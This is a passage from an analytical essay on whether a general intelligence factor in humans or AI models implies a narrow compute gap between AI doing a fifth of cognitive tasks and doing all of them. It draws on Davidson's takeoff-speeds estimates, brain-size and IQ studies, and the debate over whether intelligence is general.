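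They also warn that the range of species in a sample affects the result. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.2 within every species. If each test has a variance of 1 within a species, 0.2 of that is shared between the tests and 0.8 is specific to each. Suppose also that pooling species with different average abilities adds 3 to the variance of each test, all of it shared. The correlation then rises to (0.2 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.8, although the structure of each animal's mind has not changed.

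G and g may have different causes. Arden and Zietsch observe that harmful mutations could produce g but not G. Differences in brain size or nerve-fibre insulation might produce G by improving many separate abilities at once. So even a strong G wouldn't show that capable species have more of one general capacity, or that clever people have more of whatever separates humans from chimpanzees.

### Are AI models more like species?

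People share one basic brain design and differ in fairly small ways, whereas AI models can differ by orders of magnitude in size, as well as in architecture and training data. A collection of models is therefore more like a sample of primates ranging from lemurs to chimpanzees than like a school class, and a general factor across models is closer to G than to g.

This makes a large factor easy to get. A collection that includes both very small and very large models will produce high correlations for the same reason that pooling species does. If one component accounts for more of the variance among models than among people, that is no reason to think a model's abilities are more unified than a person's.

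On the other hand, G is more relevant to forecasters. They want to know what will happen when developers build a much more capable system, and comparisons between species involve minds of very different capability. If the primate evidence is a guide, more capable systems should be better at most things. The evidence doesn't show whether one capacity improved or many did, which matters for premise 3 but not for the weaker version of the argument.

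The comparison with species has limits too. Related species inherit traits from common ancestors, so 62 species count as fewer than 62 independent cases. Models are even less independent, because developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text. The best equivalent of individuals within a species would be models of the same size and design that differ only in small details of their training.

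### Are human minds general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

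Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

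LeCun and three co-authors answered in a longer paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Many animals can do things that people can't, such as finding their way by echoes. They write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, with limited time, memory and attention it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

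They are right that a human brain can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so the number of rules that give a yes or no answer from them is 2 to the power of 1,024, which has 309 digits. But almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody has any reason to learn, so the fraction is a poor measure of how useful a human mind is.

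Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weaker than it sounds. With unlimited time, a program that tried every possible rule would eventually find the right one, but nobody would call it intelligent. People differ from such a program because they can learn many useful things in a few years each. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, and say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". They want AI researchers to aim for the same adaptability and to measure how fast a system learns new tasks.

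Much of the disagreement is therefore over what "general" should mean. Premise 3 requires only a mind that can learn most of the tasks people pay for, not everything computable, and human minds collectively meet that standard. Yudkowsky takes a similar view. He agrees that no mind can solve every problem, but thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude that there is nothing special about how much more humans can learn than chimpanzees.

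Another argument from Goldfeder and colleagues does bear on the premise. They say that, with the same resources, a system that concentrates on a narrow task can usually improve more than one that also has to cover unrelated tasks. This is convincing if the tasks are unrelated. But if they share a lot of mental work, as Yudkowsky thinks, practice on one also helps with others, and a broad system may lose little or even do better than a narrow one.

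### Breadth without an underlying capacity

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping intelligence from the evaluation of AI and measuring generality directly. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks:

generality of M = average of f(t) over the tasks t

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and more common tasks count for more. The definition includes no underlying property that produces the performance. Dhar and colleagues use the term "realism" for the belief that such a property exists, and argue that a model can be general without having one.

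They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for the best average result across all three sports, and the robot learns skills that carry over between them. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that "athletic intelligence" exists and tries to build it, but no single version can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports.

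The definition is sensible, but the story does little to support the claim about realism. Dhar and colleagues stipulate that athletic intelligence can't work. The successful robot has also learned something that helps it in all three sports, and someone who believes in a general capacity could reasonably say that this is one.

Systems with the same average score can also differ in how their successes are distributed across levels of difficulty. Suppose there are ten levels, with equal numbers of tasks at each. One system does every task up to level 5 and none above it, while another does half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but the first system's failures are much easier to predict. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a measure, adapted from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, that is higher when successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. It gives the first system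 about 0.32 and the second 0.16. However, the formula as they write it also lowers the score as ability increases, so a system that did every task at all ten levels would get only 0.11.

Measuring breadth this way avoids the dispute over g but also removes a reason to expect a threshold. If generality is only an average over tasks, a model's mastery of 20 tasks is no reason to expect it to master the next 20 soon, unless the tasks have something in common.

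## What a threshold of general ability would be

Premises 1 to 4 are about abilities, but premise 5 is also about tasks. Moravec pictures AI as water rising over a landscape of tasks, and in that picture premise 5 is true only if most of the land is at about the same height.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

In premise 5, a threshold is a level of ability around which most tasks become feasible. Some people who write about AI also use the word for a sudden jump in ability, and others for a property that a mind either has or lacks. It can also refer to the removal of a bottleneck, a single weakness that had been holding back performance on many tasks.

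Any of these can happen without the others. A system that improves steadily can quickly become able to do most tasks if the tasks are about equally difficult. A sudden jump might improve only one skill, or leave the system unable to do most tasks. A mind could acquire an all-or-nothing property long before it could do much with it, and removing one bottleneck might only expose another.

Human g supplies none of the four. It varies continuously, with most people near the middle and fewer toward the ends, and psychologists have found no level at which a person suddenly becomes able to do most things. A job may have a minimum IQ in practice, but that minimum comes from the job's demands.

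IQ is even less suitable for locating a threshold, because it is a rank. If everyone became able to do twice as many kinds of work, test publishers would rescale the scores and the average would still be 100. The scale also has no true zero. An IQ of 0 is 6.7 standard deviations below the average, a score that fewer than one person in 70 billion would get if the bell curve held that far down. It doesn't mean a complete absence of intelligence, so nobody can use the scale to measure how far a mind is from having no intelligence or how far it is from a threshold.

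### Why correlations leave the gap's width open

Even if scores on different tasks correlate perfectly, the tasks need not become feasible together, as simple algebra shows. A forecaster therefore can't infer a threshold from the positive manifold.

Suppose that one capacity determines everything a system can do. Call the system's ability minus a task's difficulty its margin on that task:

margin of system i on task j = ability of i − difficulty of j

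The system can do the task if its margin is zero or more. To correlate two tasks, a statistician first subtracts each task's average from the scores on it. The average margin on task j is the average ability of all the systems minus the difficulty of j, so the subtraction gives

(ability of i − difficulty of j) − (average ability − difficulty of j) = ability of i − average ability

Subtracting each task's mean margin cancels out its difficulty. Three systems with abilities of 2, 5 and 8 have margins of 1, 4 and 7 on a task of difficulty 1, and margins of −7, −4 and −1 on a task of difficulty 9. After the subtraction, both sets become −3, 0 and 3. The two tasks therefore correlate at 1, although all three systems can do the easy one and none can do the hard one. The correlation is 1 for any two tasks, however far apart their difficulties are.

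Suppose there are ten equally valuable tasks, evenly spaced in difficulty, and ability rises by one unit each time effective compute grows tenfold. Davidson's effective FLOP gap runs from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them, or from two tasks to ten in this example.

| Spacing between tasks | Correlation between any two tasks | Effective FLOP gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 orders of magnitude |
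| 0.125 | 1 | 1 order of magnitude |

If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the first gap would take 16 years to cross and the second 2 years. The correlations are identical, so a forecaster could not use factor analysis of these margins to determine which to expect.

Real systems also have individual strengths and weaknesses, which lower the correlations. The task difficulties still cancel, so the lower correlations don't measure the width either. If arithmetic were easy and plumbing hard for all AI models, subtracting each task's average would remove that difference. A population of models could therefore share an extremely uneven profile and still produce a strong general factor.

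*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. This percentage does not determine the size of the gap, which could be 1 order of magnitude or 8 even if the factor accounted for all the variance.

The correlations are exactly 1 only for margins, but researchers often know only whether a system passed or failed. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider a population in which each member does every task up to some difficulty and none above it. They conclude that the correlations will be high but not perfect. Tasks that are closer in difficulty correlate more strongly. If eight of ten such systems pass one task and seven pass another, the correlation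 is 0.76, but if only two pass the second task, it is 0.25.

Pass-or-fail correlations therefore contain some information about how far apart the tasks are, but only relative to the systems tested. If ten systems with abilities from 1 to 10 are tested on tasks with difficulties from 1 to 10, dividing every ability and difficulty by eight puts the tasks one eighth as far apart but doesn't change which systems pass which tasks. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know how much effective compute went into each system. With that information, the researcher can see how much compute it took to pass each task without using the correlations.

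### Measuring difficulty

Psychologists have a standard method for estimating ability and difficulty together, called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) says the method is attractive for AI research mainly because it places models and questions on one scale, which separates a benchmark's difficulty from the capability of the models that take it. A simple failure rate can't separate them because it depends on which models took the test. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used the method to estimate question difficulty in 25 benchmarks.

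Language models behave quite like the systems in the worked example, at least within a benchmark. *Zipbench* (2026) ordered the questions in four well-known benchmarks by difficulty and plotted how often each of 20 language models succeeded. Each model did well up to a certain difficulty, then dropped sharply and mostly failed on harder questions. The drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger models. Some decline is inevitable, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from models' own answers. The more informative result is that one order of difficulty suited all 20 models, weak and strong.

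Not every mind or machine has such a clear cutoff. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 72 they had met before. For most of the rats, the success rate hardly changed as the number of smells grew, although researchers who use this test commonly assume that a rat copes until its memory is full and then fails. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed on easy ones that followed a different kind of rule.

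Whether or not the cutoff is sharp, the width of the gap depends on how the tasks are spread along the scale. The spread can be wide even within one field. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) put four programming benchmarks on a single scale. GSO, in which the task is to make existing code run faster, was the hardest on average, while difficulty varied widely within Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The units on such a scale come from the statistical model, so a forecaster would still have to work out how much compute each unit requires.

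### Davidson's subtasks

The best reason to expect tasks to bunch together comes from Davidson's toy model in the *Takeoff speeds report*, and it has little to do with g. In the model, AI masters 100 subtasks in random order, each job requires 90 of them, and employers can't use AI for part of a job until it can do 80 of the 90. For example, employers might have an AI system that writes presentations, but only from a plan that someone has first formatted for it.

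The averages are easy to work out. The 90 subtasks that a job requires divide the sequence of 100 into 91 stretches: one before the first required subtask, one after the last, and one between each pair of neighbours. The ten subtasks that the job doesn't require fall into these stretches at random, so each stretch contains 10/91 of one on average. The 80th required subtask has 80 stretches before it, which puts it at step

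80 + 80 × 10/91 = 88.8

and the 90th comes at step

90 + 90 × 10/91 = 99.9

AI makes no difference to any job for the first 79 steps. Partial use begins at about step 89 on average and never later than step 90. Nine jobs in ten become fully automatable only at the last step, because each job has a 90% chance of requiring the subtask AI masters last.

This can make jobs similar in difficulty even when their subtasks vary widely, in which case the jobs would form a plateau in Moravec's landscape. If the 100 subtasks were evenly spread over 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute, the average job would go from partial use to full automation in about 0.9 of an order of magnitude.

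The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that employers need 80 of the 90 subtasks before they can start using AI. If they needed only 18, partial use would begin at about step 20 and the gap would cover most of the sequence. Employers have good reasons to find ways of using AI early, and Davidson acknowledges that they might restructure a job so that it needs different subtasks. He replies that restructuring takes time, while his definition allows only a year for it and he forecasts that the whole transition would take under 20 years even if the gap is large.

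The other assumption is that the last few subtasks are no harder than the rest. Suppose the last five each required another tenfold increase in compute, while the others stayed as closely spaced as before. Going from step 89 to step 100 would then take about 5.5 orders of magnitude more compute. AI would still fully automate most jobs at about the same time, but only after a long period in which it did most of the work in every job and people did the rest.

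Davidson also gives a reason to expect some tasks to be much harder than others. AI learns a task faster if it finds out within a second whether it did well than if the result takes a year to appear. A year is about 30 million seconds, so if training compute rose in proportion to the wait, with model size fixed, the task with the year-long wait would need about 7.5 orders of magnitude more. He puts little weight on this calculation because researchers dispute whether the delay matters in that way. But running a company and raising a child both involve long waits for results, so delayed feedback could plausibly make the last few subtasks the hard ones.

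### What each account of g would mean for machines

If the common-cause account is right and machines have something similar, the worked example applies to them, but it does not determine how wide the gap is. A supporter could add that people design jobs for other people, so most jobs must be within reach of somebody in the ordinary human range. That is a good reason to expect jobs to be close together in difficulty for people. The same reasoning applies to machines only if roughly the same jobs are hard for them and the human range corresponds to a small range of compute.

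Thomson's sampling account has more to offer. His bonds were small mental elements that different tests share, much as Davidson's jobs share subtasks. If a job becomes feasible only once all of its elements are in place, the number of elements per job has a large effect on timing. For 100 elements that AI masters in random order, and a large number of jobs that each require a random selection of them, the timing is roughly as follows:

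| Elements each job requires | Step at which AI can do a fifth of jobs | Steps left until it can do all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 |
| 5 | 73 | 27 |
| 10 | 86 | 14 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 |

Jobs that require ten elements each are already bunched fairly closely, although two of them share only one element on average. By Thomson's formula, tests that each drew on a tenth of the elements would correlate at just 0.1. So a fairly narrow gap is compatible with a weak positive manifold, just as a wide gap is compatible with a perfect one. The jobs in the table bunch because a single missing element is enough to stop a job. In Thomson's own tests, a boy missing a few elements would only have scored a little lower.

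Mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow, is the account that comes closest to implying a sudden jump. In the model by van der Maas and colleagues, 16 abilities with equal limits and equal couplings all settle at

level = limit / (1 − 15 × coupling)

A coupling of 0.05 multiplies every limit by 4, a coupling of 0.06 by 10, and a coupling of 0.065 by 40. A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes the same mathematics for AI without mentioning mutualism. The commenter describes a geometric series, in which each round of improvement leads to another that is r times as large. The total is 2 times the first round if r is 0.5, 5 times if r is 0.8 and 10 times if r is 0.9, and it has no limit once r reaches 1.

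For machines, the coupling would be how much improving at one skill, such as programming, helps with another, such as planning. If this effect were stronger in larger models, a modest increase in size could bring a very large increase in ability. But in the human model the couplings are fixed and only the limits vary, so doubling all the limits only doubles all the abilities. A forecaster who relies on mutualism therefore needs evidence that the couplings grow with compute, which human test scores can't provide.

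Process overlap theory fits the idea of a bottleneck, because weak executive processes hold down performance on almost every test. In its formula, increasing executive strength from −2 to 2 raises the chance of answering a question correctly from about 12% to 86% if the person's verbal processes are already excellent. A machine with one general weakness might similarly improve at many tasks as soon as developers fixed it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) makes this kind of argument. Developers were paying large numbers of experts to write example solutions for their models to copy, which suggests that the models still lacked "the critical core of learning".

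A system can have several bottlenecks, however. Suppose a task requires three processes and a machine has a 12% chance of success on each. It completes the task about 0.2% of the time. Raising one of the three to 88% brings the total to about 1%, raising a second brings it to 9%, and raising the third brings it to 68%. Whichever weakness developers fix last will look like the critical one, even though all three mattered equally. Tasks with other bottlenecks would hardly improve, so the last fix leads to a threshold of general ability only if most tasks had no other bottleneck left.

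### Whether generality is all-or-nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. His main analogy is with universal computers, such as the Turing machine. A machine that falls just short of universality differs in kind from a universal one, because it can't run every program, however much time and memory it has.

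Ruthenis thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. People can form a concept of almost anything and then reason with it, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as one strategy, or an economist sees a mass of traders as a market. In his example, someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses is told the rules and given an hour to think. She could then easily beat an opponent who moved at random, without playing any practice games. For Ruthenis, general intelligence is the procedure that lets people plan with ideas they have just acquired.

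He doesn't expect the effects to be immediate. *Homo sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years after reaching modern brain size, and a machine might similarly acquire the procedure when the procedure was still too weak to affect much of what the machine did. He thinks training could assemble the parts gradually, with little outward sign, until they fitted together and ability rose steeply.

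The most persistent critic in the comments, who writes as cfoster0, points out that universality is a very low bar. Rule 110 is universal, yet it is just a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Ordinary computers have been universal for decades. A universal machine can run any program, but someone or something still has to find the good ones, and universality makes that no easier. cfoster0 thinks finding them is almost all of the difficulty, and that people got ahead of other animals because language and culture let them accumulate what they found.

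Ruthenis accepts that universality isn't enough. A system also needs a way to plan with whatever new ideas it forms. He thinks this is useful only to a system that already knows a great deal, which would explain why the small neural networks of the 1990s never learned to do it. cfoster0 replies that programmers have combined planning methods with universal computers in many ways without dramatic improvement. They don't resolve their disagreement about human history. Ruthenis believes that language and culture themselves require the all-or-nothing property, so he sees cfoster0's explanation as the same as his own.

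cfoster0 has the better of this exchange. The analogy shows that all-or-nothing properties exist, but the best-known example separates pocket calculators from laptops and doesn't separate useful programs from useless ones. An explanation based on accumulated knowledge also needs one fewer assumption, and it fits the finding that two-year-old children outdo chimpanzees mainly at learning from others.

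Another commenter agrees that universality is all-or-nothing but still expects no jump, because the complexity and generality of what a system has learned could increase smoothly past the point of universality without anything dramatic happening. Ruthenis answers that a universal system could build new ideas on its own earlier ones, and so would start to improve in a way that it couldn't before. The commenter grants this, but sees no reason why such feedback should be much more powerful than the feedback that already exists when AI helps people do AI research.

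Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat generality as a matter of degree. An assistant that could do every simple task and no difficult ones would be fully general up to a low level of difficulty. It could become more capable without becoming more or less general. Researchers can measure generality defined this way, whereas Ruthenis concedes that nobody could reliably tell a weak general intelligence from a very good collection of narrower skills by watching what a system does.

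Even if Ruthenis is right, his view doesn't support the argument from g. He thinks practically everybody has the property, and says minds that have it can still differ in g, so the positive manifold is not evidence for the property.

The property also might not mark the point at which AI becomes able to do most work. Ruthenis doubted that language models would ever acquire it, and predicted in *A Bear Case* that even models trained with a thousand or ten thousand times more compute would bring only subtle improvements. Progress in 2026 was much faster than that. But in a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he had given language models about a 20% chance of becoming a transformative technology or something more extreme. He said in the same comment that he was surer than ever that they would not become generally intelligent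 in his sense. If a system could transform the economy without this property, a forecaster who knew exactly when machines would acquire it might still not know the width of the effective FLOP gap.

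## From IQ points to training compute

To estimate the width of the effective FLOP gap from human test scores, a forecaster needs a way to convert IQ points into compute. Brain size is the obvious candidate. People with larger brains score slightly higher on average, so if a larger brain does more computation, brain size can link IQ to compute. Davidson worked out a conversion in the *Takeoff speeds report*, taking most of the reasoning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

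### Davidson's calculation

After a few hours reading the research, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. He assumed that a brain's computing power is proportional to its volume, and that making an AI model 10% larger helps it as much as 10% more computing power helps a person.

Growing tenfold takes about 24 increases of 10%, since 1.1^24 is nearly 10. At 4.5 IQ points each, these add up to about 110 points. Davidson's intuition is that raising a mind's IQ from 45 to 155 would take it from doing less than 20% of cognitive tasks to doing practically all of them. A model ten times larger would therefore cross the gap.

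Training that model costs more than ten times as much. Under a rule that researchers call Chinchilla scaling, developers increase the training data in step with the size of the model. A tenfold larger model does ten times the arithmetic on each piece of data and gets ten times as much data, which makes 100 times the compute, or 2 orders of magnitude. In general:

gap = 2 × span in IQ points / (24.2 × points per 10%)

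Davidson also gives two ways to get a smaller gap. People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a tenfold larger human brain would use only ten times as much compute over a lifetime. If AI training works similarly, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1 and the gap is 1 order of magnitude. The second way is to use a narrower IQ range. Going from 70 to 125 is half as far, which also gives 1 order of magnitude. With both changes, the gap is only half an order of magnitude, or about three times as much compute.

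The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* favours the first change because they know of no evidence that people with bigger brains learn from more data. But machines are given more data as they grow, so they might gain more from size than people do.

### How closely brain size and IQ go together

The first study to compare IQ with brain volume measured from scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. Larger studies have found much weaker correlations. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) put the correlation at 0.24 in more than 8,000 people, and found that reported correlations had fallen over the years. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates, and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) also found 0.24, across 194 samples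 and more than 26,000 people. In 2019 Gideon Nave and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 British adults, after adjusting for age, sex, height and social background.

To turn a correlation into points per 10%, we need to know how much brains vary. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about 10% of the average, a correlation of 0.3 means that a brain 10% larger goes with 0.3 of a standard deviation of IQ, which is 4.5 points. So Davidson's figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, a little higher than the large studies support. Lower correlations make the gap wider:

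| Correlation | IQ points per 10% | IQ points for a tenfold larger brain | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 145 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 4.5 | 109 | 2.0 |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 87 | 2.5 |
| 0.19 | 2.9 | 69 | 3.2 |

The top row is plausible. *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017) argues that 0.24 is too low, partly because the 2015 meta-analysis mixed healthy people with patients. Short or unreliable IQ tests also weaken the correlation, and the 2022 meta-analysis did find the strongest correlations in healthy samples and on tests with higher g loadings.

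The 10% figure is also uncertain. *The evolution of human intelligence* (2006) estimates from brain scans that genes alone produce a standard deviation of about 7.8% of the average, so the total standard deviation must be at least that large. Redwood Research uses 12%. With a correlation of 0.3, a standard deviation of 8% gives a gap of 1.6 orders of magnitude, and 12% gives 2.4.

Volume may also be a poor measure of computing power. Davidson cites a study of 94 brains in which a 10% larger brain had only about 7.7% more neurons. If neurons matter more than volume, 10% more computing power corresponds to 5.8 IQ points, and the gap shrinks to about 1.6. He left this adjustment out to be cautious. Redwood Research speculates that computing power may instead grow faster than volume, because larger brains may have more connections per neuron.

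None of these corrections changes the answer by much more than one order of magnitude. The weaker steps come later in the calculation.

### Extrapolating from 10% to tenfold

If the standard deviation is 10%, about 95% of people have brains within 20% of the average size. Apart from people with severe disorders, nobody has a brain ten times the size of anybody else's, so the studies can't show the effect of a tenfold difference.

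Davidson assumes that each 10% increase in brain size adds the same number of IQ points, however large the brain already is. A straight-line alternative would add 4.5 points for each extra tenth of an average brain. For a brain 20% larger than average, the two methods differ by less than half a point, which is too little for any study to detect. For a brain ten times the average size, Davidson's method adds about 110 points and the straight line adds 405. The straight line also implies an IQ of 55 for a person with no brain, which makes Davidson's assumption more sensible but doesn't show that it is correct.

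His method treats a person with an IQ of 155 as equivalent to an average person with a brain 3.2 times as large. But if the correlation between IQ and brain size is 0.3, people with an IQ of 155 should have brains only about 11% larger than average, and people with an IQ of 45 should have brains about 11% smaller. Most of the difference in IQ between the two groups must come from something other than brain size.

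This helps to explain why Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review of Davidson's work, got a very small gap when he compared the brains of "dumb" and "smart" people directly. Davidson's version is more useful here because effective compute also counts better algorithms. The relevant question is therefore how much larger a brain would have to be to gain 110 points from size alone.

The calculation also treats IQ points as equal units, like centimetres. In it, a 10% larger brain adds 4.5 points whether the starting IQ is 45 or 150, although IQ shows only rank. Redwood Research's essay shows how much the choice of scale can matter. It describes in two ways what a tenfold increase in effective compute does for a model that already matches top professionals. In one, the model gains about 1.2 standard deviations, and in the other its rank improves twentyfold. Over six orders of magnitude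 of effective compute, the first gives a gain of 7.2 standard deviations. The second gives a gain of only about 3 standard deviations for a model that starts as the tenth best in a profession of 2 million.

The span from 45 to 155 is not based on measurement either. Only about one person in 8,000 scores below 45, and about as many score above 155. Very few jobs require an IQ of 155, which is a reason to prefer Davidson's narrower span, but no one has measured what share of cognitive tasks people at any given IQ can do.

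### Whether larger brains cause higher IQs

The exchange rate is useful only if extra brain size produces the extra points. Redwood Research mentions two reasons it might not. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better built.

Comparing siblings removes some of these explanations, because siblings grow up in the same household and have the same ancestry. In 2019 James Lee and his colleagues did this with data on 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study. Within families, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Earlier, smaller studies had failed to find this link, so this is the best evidence that size itself matters. It isn't conclusive, because one sibling may inherit more harmful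 mutations than the other. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.18 gives a gap of about 3.4 orders of magnitude.

The gap is very sensitive to this step. If only half of a correlation of 0.24 came from brain size, a 10% larger brain would add 1.8 IQ points and the gap would be 5 orders of magnitude, as wide as Davidson's evidence from AI suggests.

Sex differences in brain size are another reason for doubt. Men's brains are about 10% larger on average, which should raise their average IQ by 4.5 points at Davidson's rate, yet men and women have about the same average IQ. Women's brains must make up for their smaller size in some way that a calculation based only on volume leaves out. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues conclude that treating brain size as a direct stand-in for differences in human intelligence is unwarranted.

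### Checking the rate against AI models

A more direct test is to see how quickly AI models have climbed the human scale as developers added compute. Redwood Research estimates from the brain data that each order of magnitude of training compute should add between 3 and 6 standard deviations of IQ. The lower figure assumes Chinchilla scaling, and the higher one assumes that training compute is proportional to brain size.

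AI models have improved much more slowly than that. GPT-4 used perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model before it. Its gains over GPT-3.5 on American exams, measured in standard deviations of the people who take them, were:

| Exam | Gain |
|---|---|
| AP calculus | 1.9 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| LSAT | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| SAT reading and maths | 0.5 |

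OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each scored about 1 standard deviation higher than the model before on programming and maths contests. Each probably used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training as the model before, so the overall rate is about 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude of compute. At that rate, a model would need about 7 orders of magnitude more compute, not 2, to gain 110 IQ points.

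Exams measure a narrow range of skills, and the compute figures are partly guesswork. Go also gives a faster rate. Davidson estimated that a Go program needed 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more compute to go from intermediate amateur to the best in the world, and half as many orders of magnitude if it started just below professional level. But Go is a single game with a clear score and unlimited practice.

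Redwood Research puts much more weight on the record of AI models than on brains, though the brain data raise its estimate slightly. It also expects AI to move closer to the human rate once models are far beyond human ability. This wouldn't help Davidson's calculation much, because the effective FLOP gap ends when AI can do everything people can.

### Chimpanzees and rats

Davidson makes a similar estimate by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, and he allows another factor of three for better "software". If a chimpanzee couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks and a human can do all of them, a roughly tenfold improvement is enough to cross the gap. That would take 1 order of magnitude more training compute if compute grows in proportion to the improvement, or 2 with Chinchilla scaling.

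In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson leaves out the factor for software. A model three times larger would then need about ten times the compute. He adds that brain size and IQ suggest much the same thing, because at 5 IQ points per 10% increase in brain size (he had rounded up from 4.5), tripling brain size would add about 60 points.

The agreement is less impressive when the exchange rate is applied in reverse. At the original rate, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would lose about 52 points, leaving an IQ of 48. Many people with an IQ around 48 can hold a conversation, but no chimpanzee can. Something besides brain size must therefore separate the two species. Davidson's factor for software allows for this, but nobody knows how large that factor should be.

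The result also depends on the choice of animal. A rat's brain is about 100 times smaller than a human's, or effectively 1,000 times smaller once Davidson allows for software. He doesn't think it crazy that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. In that case the gap would be 4 to 6 orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but no experiment could show what rats would be able to do after millions of years of selection for such tasks.

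The reviewer offers some support for applying Chinchilla scaling across species, noting that animals with more neurons in the cortex take longer to develop. Cats, with 250 million, take about two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, and humans, with 16 billion, take about eight months. Larger-brained species may therefore learn from more data. The reviewer's main doubt about the comparison with AI is that primates all have similar brains, so a scaled-up chimpanzee would probably overtake people at most things at about the same time, but an AI system built quite differently might not.

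### Davidson's own objection

Davidson thinks the biggest problem with all these estimates is that they put minds on a single scale, while AI has large advantages over people at some tasks and not others. Calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in her head. Machines could take over a fifth of cognitive work in a similar way, long before they are generally capable.

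Davidson suggests that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. But tractors and threshing machines did not bring their makers anywhere near automating the remaining tasks.

Alexander makes the same point about language models. Even in 2023, they could write coherent essays with good spelling, which many people can't. He therefore suspected that comparing AI to people of low intelligence "may be a bad way of looking at things."

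The reviewer illustrates the objection with a map of tasks. A task's horizontal position is the lowest IQ at which a person can do it, and its height is how hard it is for machines compared with people. The brain-size calculation measures only the horizontal distance, but automation has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, which takes longer unless all the tasks are at the same height. Human IQ can therefore give only a minimum for the gap, possibly a very loose one.

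This seems right, and it is damaging to the argument from g, because a calculation that assumes premise 4 can't be evidence for it.

### How much weight the brain evidence carries

Davidson adjusted for the objection by raising his figures. The human calculation gave him about 1 order of magnitude overall, and he turned this into a weak best guess of 2 to 3. He then listed it with seven other considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

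| Evidence | Effect on the gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI at the time | lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Tasks with long waits for feedback | more than 5 | 2 |
| Differences in AI progress between domains | about 5 | 4 |
| AI progress within a domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across species | about 3 | 2 |
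| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

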